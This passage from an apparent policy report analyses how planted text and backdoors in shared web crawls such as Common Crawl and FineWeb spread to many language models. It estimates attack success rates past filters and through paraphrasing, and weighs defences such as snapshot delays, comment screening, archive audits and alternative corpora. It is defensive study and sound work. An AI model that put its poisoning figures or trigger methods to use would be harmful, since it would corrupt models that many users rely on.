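| Who can detect a problem | The developer; outsiders only by questioning the service | Anyone can test the weights, but only the developer can search the corpus | Anyone can test the weights and search the corpus |
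| Who can repair it | The developer, for every customer at once | The developer in new versions; each user in their own copy | The same people, and outsiders can also find and delete the documents |
| How far it spreads | To everyone who uses the service, and to models trained on its outputs | To every copy and adapted version, including commercial products | To copies and adapted versions, and to other models trained on the same corpus |

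### What attackers learn from a published pipeline

Publishing a corpus and its filters helps attackers as well as researchers. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see inside a developer's pipeline and doesn't know which pages the developer will crawl, but can run any filtering tools that others have published. They warn that projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and tools. They add that the amount an attacker could gain from this "remains to be analyzed".

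In their own small test, GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote the comments with no clear gain. But the test covered only wording changes against one pipeline, and a stronger model might do better.

We can at least put an upper limit on the advantage. In their estimate, 5.5 percent of captured comments got past the filters. Even perfect knowledge of the filters couldn't get more than 100 percent past them, so the inclusion rate could rise from 0.13 percent to no more than

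0.034 × 0.719 × 1 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percent, which is about 18 times as high. The real advantage lies somewhere between nothing and that.

Keeping filters secret wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage. Developers borrow filtering rules from each other, so someone who has studied Dolma 3's filters might also know something about a closed developer's. A large enough publisher may not need to know anything about filters to get its pages into training data, as the millions of Russian state media pages in FineWeb suggest.

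Timing also limits what an attacker gains from a published corpus, because it is too late to add text to that version. The published filters help the attacker only against later corpora that use similar filters, but such reuse is common. For example, the Olmo team adopted most of DCLM's rules for Dolma 3.

### Who can find planted text

Anyone can question a closed model through its service, which may be enough to reveal a slanted opinion that appears without a trigger. But outsiders can't search the model's training data or test the base model from which the developer made the assistant.

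DFRLab needed access to the base model for its tests, in which Llama completed an RT article almost word for word. DFRLab says post-training hides this kind of memorization in ordinary chatbots. It chose a fairly old model partly because few large base models are public. Open weights don't always make such a test possible, because a developer may publish only the post-trained version.

With an open-data model, outsiders can also look for the source of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data and highlights passages that appear there word for word. It relies on an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, because each comparison halves the part that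 remains. With a single index, a search would take about

log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42

comparisons instead of trillions.

Most short phrases appear somewhere in so much text, so the tool shows only the most distinctive matches. For each matching passage, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens,

p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. An answer of average length, 458 tokens, yields about 23 passages, for each of which the tool retrieves up to ten documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. When GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the first one shown averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many are only loosely related to the answer.

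Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's answer didn't necessarily cause it. The tool also looks only for exact wording, so if a model learned a false belief from thousands of differently worded comments, its answer might match none of them. A backdoor is even harder to trace, because someone has to see the planted behaviour first, and a string of random characters is unlikely to match anything. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of such methods, adds that some of them find only sources that would justify an answer, not where the model learned it.

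Researchers are also working on tracing methods that can cope with rewording. *DataDignity* (2026) trained existing models further on fictional encyclopedia articles written for the study and on reworded versions of them, then asked the models about the contents. A tracing method has to rank the documents that most likely support each answer, without being fooled by decoys. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know where the models learned them. But each method receives the full set of candidate documents, which outsiders don't have for a closed model or for most open-weight ones.

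The developer of a closed model has its training data. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has access to all its training data, so OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to trace suspicious answers internally. Customers would have to trust the company to investigate and to report what it found.

When researchers can't get a model's training corpus, they sometimes search a similar one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for text that might explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The models' corpora weren't public, so the researchers searched an open corpus from the Olmo 3 project. They think the models' corpora are probably similar to it, since web crawls make up most of both, but they can't tell whether the models were trained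 on the documents they found.

Open corpora could provide an early warning for companies that publish nothing. If closed and open developers collect many of the same pages, someone who finds planted text in Dolma 3 has probably found a problem for closed developers too, and those developers can search their own data for it. The warning would be most useful when the corpora overlap a lot, which is also when shared data is dangerous.

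Searching a substitute corpus can also give misleading results. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used an existing index of Dolma 1.7 to study OLMo 2, even though about 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from DCLM-Baseline. Some of the documents it retrieved may therefore not have been in OLMo 2's training data. OLMo 2's actual corpus is public, whereas the paper lists no pretraining data for Llama 3.

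Outside detection also depends on people using the models that outsiders can inspect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with available training data made up 79.3 percent of downloads up to 2022, but only 39.8 percent by 2025. The study covers image and speech models as well as language models, and some of the fall may reflect a change in which kinds of model people want. The most open language models have a small audience. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives 14.8 million downloads for the Allen Institute's models between August 2025 and late March 2026, compared with 153.6 million in February 2026 alone for Alibaba's Qwen models, which have open weights.

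### Replacing a faulty model

The developer of a closed model can switch every customer to a new version on the same day. If the developer knows a backdoor's trigger, it can also block requests that contain the trigger while it works on a repair. But it still needs an unaffected model to switch to, and an older version may have learned from the same documents, as OLMoE and OLMo 2 both learned from DCLM-Baseline.

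Developers can't do this with weights that people have already downloaded. They can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but they don't know who has the old one. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, install it on many machines and never contact the public site again. Cloud services may also keep their own copies, and deleting the original page wouldn't remove any of these copies.

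Other people also redistribute the weights of open models. Longpre and colleagues found that over 22 percent of downloads of recently created models came from three organisations that mostly convert models into more convenient formats. Someone who got a model from one of them might never see a warning on the original developer's page.

When a model is closed, every customer depends on one company to find and repair its flaws. More people can look for flaws in an open-weight model, and anyone who finds one can fix their own copy without permission. They can also test the repair themselves, whereas a closed model's customers mostly have to trust the developer's claim that a repair works.

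A made-up example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model with a planted flaw, and we add up the months for which each is exposed over three years. If the model is closed and its developer finds and fixes the flaw after 12 months, the total is

1,000 × 12 = 12,000 company-months.

If the model is open-weight, outsiders might find the flaw after three months, but a fraction s of the companies might never replace their copies. The total is then

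1,000 × 3 + 1,000 × s × 33.

Open and closed release do equally well when s, the share of companies that keep the old version, is 9/33, or about 27 percent. Open weights do better below that share and worse above it. If the closed developer never notices the flaw, open weights do better as long as anyone replaces their copy. But if outsiders take just as long as the closed developer to find the flaw, open weights can't do better.

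There seem to be no good measurements of the delay or of s, but there are some signs of how quickly people change models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Lambert and Brand looked at OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Meta's share of its open-model traffic fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. The data include only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means Meta had no model in the top ten. People who use open models through a service like this can apparently abandon one almost as fast as a closed developer can replace its own.

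Companies that have built a product around their own copy may be much slower to replace it. Download counts don't show how slow, partly because many downloads are automated. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 still get a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attribute to outdated software that fetches the models automatically without really using them. For instance, a popular program for running language models downloads a small 2022 model called OPT-125M whenever it runs its own tests. Old models may therefore look more popular than they are. The counts also miss continued use, so a bank that downloaded a model in 2024 and still uses it every day would not appear in this year's figures.

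### How many models descend from a few bases

The argument that open weights increase variety depends on people adapting models in different ways. People do produce many adapted models, known as derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, gives 151,448, which is 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba probably uses a looser definition, since Hugging Face's March count rises above 200,000 if it includes all models with Qwen in their tags.

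New derivatives are concentrated on one family. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of them rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11 percent from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024. They count only language models with more than five downloads, and leave out copies that people have merely converted for use on their own computers. If we pick two of the February derivatives at random, the chance that both descend from Qwen or both from a Meta model is

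0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49.

About half of all pairs therefore have base models from the same developer. Fewer may share a pretraining run, because Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models over several generations. But a developer probably reuses much of its data from one generation to the next.

Some figures exaggerate how concentrated model downloads are. Hugging Face says that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 different models, which they got by combining the top 200 from each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's claim appears to be a misreading of theirs.

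The leading base model also changes quickly. Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, before Meta and then Qwen took the lead. This turnover limits how long a flaw unique to one base model spreads to new derivatives. It helps less with a flaw in web data, because each new leader may have been trained on the same pages as the last.

Closed products can also be built on open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor, which sells a coding tool, made its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model. A customer could be exposed to a flaw in an open-weight model without having chosen that model or knowing that the product was built on it.

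### Whether adapted models become independent

Much of what people do to open models isn't meant to change their behaviour. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over as many as five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from it, only five were fine-tuned. The other 13 were quantised, which means their parameters were stored at lower precision so that the models would run on cheaper hardware. Kapoor and colleagues count quantisation as a way of customising a model, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a belief or a backdoor.

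Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, though it adds very little text. Liu and colleagues report that the largest OLMo 2 model learned from about 4.6 trillion tokens before post-training and 1.6 billion during it, a ratio of nearly 2,900 to 1. A company adapting a finished model for its business would probably use far fewer tokens. These proportions don't show how much of the original behaviour remains, because a small amount of text can have a large effect, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed.

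Whether the new text relates to the flaw matters more. Post-training removed most of a planted preference in one experiment, but some backdoors survived it in others. If ten companies adapted the same poisoned base model, their assistants would therefore probably differ in tone, in what they refuse and perhaps in their opinions of Boeing. All ten could still respond to the same trigger, so customers couldn't rely on the differences they see to judge whether the models share a hidden flaw.

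Adaptation may do more to reduce shared everyday errors, since Bommasani and colleagues found that even small changes to RoBERTa made the adapted models' failures coincide less. But all of those models had the same base, so we can't tell from the experiment whether two adaptations of Qwen fail as independently as an adaptation of Qwen and one of Llama.

Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. However, they measured this from the models' descriptions, such as their licences, languages and intended tasks, which can match even when the models make different mistakes. To study inherited flaws, researchers would have to ask many descendants of several base models the same questions, then check whether models with the same base give the same wrong answers more often than equally accurate models with different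 bases.

More important for repair, Laufer and colleagues also found that documentation tends to get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next, and that about a third of the models on Hugging Face have no description page. Researchers can trace descent only when developers declare which model they started from. The nearly identical wrong answers given by Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 suggest that some connections never become public. If someone discovered a flaw in a widely used base model, many people might not know that their own model descended from it.

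The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, argues that when developers release weights without data or code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". This seems right for choices about pretraining data. A company can retrain an open-weight model to answer differently, but it can't remove a document from the corpus and see what the model would have been like without it. It could do this with an open-data model if it had the money to repeat the pretraining.

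### Whether open-weight and smaller developers filter less

DFRLab thinks propaganda in Common Crawl is a particular danger for the open-weight community and smaller developers. It says they are more likely to build on public data and "less likely to implement rigorous data quality controls". It offers no figures for either claim.

Baack's findings support the claim about public data, although OpenAI, which has its own crawler, also used Common Crawl for GPT-6 Astra.

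The claim about filtering is harder to support. The Russian state media in FineWeb show that a lot of propaganda gets through the filters of a widely used open corpus. DFRLab also got Llama to recall the phone numbers and addresses of public relations firms, and takes this as a sign that Meta's quality controls missed them. This is weak evidence, because there is no obvious reason for a quality filter to reject a correct phone number.

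Other evidence, however, suggests that open developers do filter their training data. DCLM's pipeline discards more than 98 percent of its raw text. TildeOpen's developer, which is far smaller than Meta, deliberately filtered out Russian propaganda. DFRLab could not get Meta's open-weight Llama to reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, which doesn't prove that Meta filtered them out but doesn't show that it was careless either.

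The claim also largely conflates small developers with open-weight developers. Alibaba, Meta and Google all publish weights and are among the largest companies in the world. Many small developers never filter a web crawl because they start from one of those companies' models. Their exposure depends far more on how well that company filtered its data than on their own standards.

Closed developers may well filter their training data better than open ones, but outsiders can't check. Closed developers have money, staff and a reputation to protect, and they can see from users' conversations where their models go wrong. However, OpenAI doesn't say how it filtered the Common Crawl text in Astra's training data, and nobody outside the company can give Astra's base model the first sentence of an RT article to see whether it completes the rest. Open corpora may look worse than closed ones because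 their flaws are public. To compare them fairly, someone would have to run the same propaganda articles through a closed developer's filters and through FineWeb's, and count how many got past each.

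## Ways to reduce the shared risk

Developers and publishers can protect shared sources so that less planted or biased text gets in. They can also use different sources from one another, so that a problem in one source affects fewer models. Protecting a shared source usually takes less work because one repair helps everyone who uses it, but they all then depend on that repair.

### Safer datasets and snapshots

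Some image datasets now include hashes, which stop an attacker from swapping a picture after collection but also reject pictures with harmless changes. A looser check could accept pictures that look nearly the same and so keep more of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this would be safe, because an attacker could design a poisoned picture that passes the check.

For Wikipedia's snapshots, they propose two changes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to come just before the copy. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on the English edition. If copying took 24 hours, the share of articles safe from a single malicious edit would be about

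1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90.

The remaining 10 percent is more than the 6.5 percent of edits estimated to get into a snapshot today. But the 6.5 percent is a deliberately low estimate from a different calculation, so it isn't clear how much random order would help by itself.

The other proposal, which seems stronger, is for Wikipedia to copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would cut the vandalism in the snapshot to about a fifth. Having training data that is a day older is a very small drawback. The delay would help less with quiet articles and languages with few moderators, and it wouldn't remove gradual edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

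### Screening pages in a web crawl

Ordinary web pages are harder to protect, partly because they can change completely between two crawls for innocent reasons, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users of a dataset could look for consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many sites. Applying this to text would make a small attack more expensive. But an operation with its own group of websites, such as Pravda, could create the consensus itself, and the check could reject true statements about obscure subjects, which may appear on only one site.

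Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to screen for planted comments, none of which they tested.

- **Separate treatment of comments.** An extraction tool could delete comments or apply stricter filters to them. Deleting them would stop this kind of attack if the tool recognised every comment, but it would also lose useful discussion. The DCLM team used popular Reddit posts as examples of good text.
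- **Less weight for open pages.** A developer could mark down pages where strangers can post without an account. About 3.4 percent of crawled pages have comments and about 23 percent of those have an open form, so even discarding all such pages would cost less than 1 percent of the crawl. Many of them are probably personal blogs, which other sources may not replace.
- **Comparison across crawls.** A developer could flag pages where new user comments have appeared since an earlier crawl. This works only for pages that the crawler has visited before, which is about half of a monthly crawl. New comments are also normal, so most flagged pages would be innocent unless the developer had another reason for suspicion, such as the same claim appearing on thousands of pages at once.

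Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using better moderation tools. Graf and colleagues found the publishing software WordPress on 85 percent of pages with comments. Based on their figures, it also ran about 79 percent of the pages that allowed posting without an account. A safer default setting in WordPress could therefore protect many sites, although existing sites might keep their old settings and a determined attacker could create accounts.

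None of this affects what a site's owner publishes. To exclude state propaganda, a developer has to judge the publisher, as TildeOpen's team did.

### Corrections at the archive

Common Crawl could do some of this screening for everyone. It leaves such sorting to the archive's users, and it could keep that policy while auditing the archive. Auditors could search each crawl for known propaganda sites and for sudden increases in pages, such as the surge in English Pravda pages, then publish a list of warnings without removing anything. Developers could decide whether to use the list, and people who study propaganda would still have their material.

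Deleting the pages from the archive would have a wider effect, because it would also protect developers who never check for propaganda. It wouldn't clean corpora already built from the archive, though. A mistaken deletion, like those caused by C4's list of bad words, would affect every later corpus drawn from the archive.

There is also a risk that developers would rely on the audit and do less themselves. Take the earlier example of five developers who each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a campaign. If the archive's auditors also have a 50 percent chance and everyone investigates independently, each developer's risk of missing the campaign falls from 50 to 25 percent. The chance that all five miss it falls from about 3 percent to

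0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percent. But if the developers stop checking because the archive has an audit, the chance that all five miss the campaign rises to 50 percent.

### The Common Pile

A developer who wants different data can start with corpora built mainly from other sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text, mostly English, from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions, patents, old books and transcripts of YouTube videos. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or openly licensed, because the aim was to avoid copyright disputes rather than poisoning.

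Part of the Common Pile still comes from Common Crawl. The team searched 52 crawls for pages with a Creative Commons licence, checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. This also gives some protection against planted text, because pages on other sites can't get into that part of the corpus. However, the Common Pile also includes forums, discussions on the software site GitHub and about 330,000 wikis, where many people can write. It differs from other corpora more in its sources than in its filters. The team used DCLM's quality classifier, although with a very low threshold, and applied rules from C4 and MassiveText to the web pages.

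Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each dataset they compared. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests. The one trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile did best on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and on ARC, which tests school science. It did clearly worse than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag, where a model must choose a sensible continuation of an everyday situation. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

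They then trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. Trained on one trillion tokens, Comma beat models with the same size and training budget, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. With two trillion, it was competitive with Llama 2, even though the team had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. A developer can apparently match the web-trained models of 2023 without relying mainly on web crawls, but there isn't yet enough openly licensed text to show that this is possible for current models.

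Kandpal and colleagues report Comma's accuracy, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as other models. Researchers could now test this fairly cheaply by comparing Comma with the first 7-billion-parameter Llama. The two models have very similar designs and were each trained on about a trillion tokens, but most of Llama's came from Common Crawl. If Comma and Llama gave the same wrong answers less often than two equally accurate web-trained models do, that would be evidence that web data causes shared errors. The test would be imperfect because both models' training data also includes Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers.

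### Common Corpus

Common Corpus depends less on the web and covers more languages. It has about two trillion tokens in six collections, and just under half of the tokens are English.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 886 | Old books and newspapers |
| Government | 407 | Laws, court cases, financial reports |
| Code | 283 | Openly licensed software |
| Science | 281 | Papers and theses |
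| Web | 73 | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Semantic | 68 | Facts from the database Wikidata, written as sentences |

Web pages make up 3.7 percent of the tokens in Common Corpus, and none come from a general crawl. Its developers compared the corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found less than 2 percent of the pages and 1 percent of the domain names in common. They hope to add openly licensed pages from web archives, which would increase the overlap.

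*Common Corpus* reports results for two models trained on this text. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as the 0.799 of Google's Gemma 3 1B. On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593. Neither model did well on those two tests, because each question has two options and guessing would score 0.5. The Common Corpus model beat OLMo 1B on all three tests, but the comparison is weak because OLMo was trained mostly on English. In an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, a model trained on the filtered Common Pile beat one trained on Common Corpus on every English test, though they note that Common Corpus contains much less English text.

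Unlike a web crawl, the old books and newspapers contain no text written to influence a language model, so an attacker would have to alter the digital copies. But old text contains outdated facts and attitudes, and the scans contain many errors. The team corrects these errors with a model based on Llama 3 8B, which may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of just correcting them. Patterns from Llama's output could therefore have entered a corpus that otherwise has little to do with Meta.

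These corpora would also become a new common source if every developer adopted them. They already overlap, since both include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and two large collections of American court cases. Using them makes a developer more independent only while its rivals mostly use something else.

### Why retraining on the same data may not be enough

Collecting different text is expensive, so it would be convenient if developers could get independent models by training several times on the same text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when this works for simple yes-or-no classifiers. If each model has a probability q of getting a particular case wrong, and each of k models learns from its own random sample, the chance that they all get it wrong is

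qᵏ.

If five models each fail with probability 0.2, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.00032. When the models are trained on the same sample, that chance depends on why they fail. If the error comes from random choices during training, retraining with new random choices can fix it. For one class of learning methods, one paper proves that the chance of a joint failure then shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

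If the sample has a gap, training again doesn't help. Suppose a fraction p of people belong to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. The chance that a sample of N people includes none of them is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a group makes up one in a million people, a random sample of a million people has about a 37 percent chance of including no one from that group. Every model trained on such a sample may then fail on the same people. With a sample of five million, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. The paper proves that in the worst case no method can avoid the need for more independent data.

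The web is not a random sample, though. A group that writes little online may be missing from every crawl, so other kinds of text would probably help more than additional web pages. The theory also assumes that the examples are correct, so it doesn't apply directly to poisoned data.

### Rewriting web text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web pages as cleaner prose before training, which can also remove planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this method on poisoned documents that had passed their filters. They split each document into passages of at most 225 words and used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

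| Planted text | Documents | What they checked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by repetition of the prompt | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is supposed to change a text's wording but keep its meaning, so it should remove gibberish, which has no meaning, and preserve a claim about Boeing. The harmful answers in the third row survived 70 percent of the time, but mostly without their triggers.

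Rewriting could therefore be a good defence against some backdoors. At the inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, getting 250 gibberish documents into a corpus takes about 190,000 attempts. If only 1.2 percent of those that pass the filters survive rewriting, it takes

250 / (0.0013 × 0.012) ≈ 16 million.

An attacker trying to plant a belief needs only about 50% more attempts. The main test used a meaningless four-letter trigger, so rewriting might remove fewer triggers that look like ordinary language. Rewriting also offers no protection if the developer trains on the original pages too.

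Rewriting might make a false claim harder to find. Nearly half of the claims that survived had lost their question-and-answer layout, which a filter could have looked for. A later quality filter may also rate a rumour from a comment section more highly once a model has turned it into encyclopedic prose. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether models learn more or less from rewritten claims than from the originals.

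A rewriting model can become a shared source of errors. If five developers collected different pages but rewrote them all with the same model, its mistakes and biases could enter all five corpora. The model might also replace an unusual but true statement with a more common false one. Developers could reduce this risk by using different rewriting models that aren't closely related. They would still have to run a model over every page they rewrite, which is expensive for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

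### What disclosure would have to show

A buyer who wants one model to check another needs to know how independent the two models are. Buying them from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, because two companies can adapt the same base model, filter the same web crawl or train on answers from the same third model.

There is a simple way to see how much this matters when a buyer averages the answers of several models. If n models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

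n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, two models are worth 1.3 independent ones and five are worth 1.7. No number of vendors can bring the total above 2. The buyer therefore needs an estimate of ρ, which a list of company names can't provide.

To judge whether two models are likely to fail together, a buyer or regulator would want to know:

- which base model each one started from, and which other models supplied answers, synthetic text or corrections
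- which corpora and crawls each developer used, with dates and the share of training tokens from each
- which extraction tools and filters the developers used, including any models that scored or rewrote pages
- how many documents the two final corpora have in common
- how often the models give the same wrong answer, compared with unrelated models of similar accuracy.

Developers could have an auditor measure the overlap between their corpora without publishing them. Each developer would compute the kind of fingerprints that FineWeb uses for deduplication and give them to the auditor, who would count the matches. If researchers later found a planted document, the auditor could also check which corpora contained a close copy. Developers might resist because the fingerprints could support a copyright claim, and publishing them would let attackers see which of their own pages were included.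 Keeping the audit confidential would avoid most of the risk from attackers but not the copyright risk.

For public datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose open records modelled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A dataset's record would list its web addresses and hashes, so users could confirm that they had all received the same version and detect whether a publisher had given altered copies to some of them. If two developers named the same logged version, outsiders would know which documents both had started from.

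Even if developers disclosed all their training data, a buyer couldn't work out the risk of joint failure from that alone, because nobody has measured how the risk changes with the amount of shared text. A buyer can measure everyday errors without any disclosure by testing both models on a few hundred past cases with known answers. Those cases are very unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden backdoor, so the buyer has to rely on what the developers or their auditors know about the data to assess that risk.
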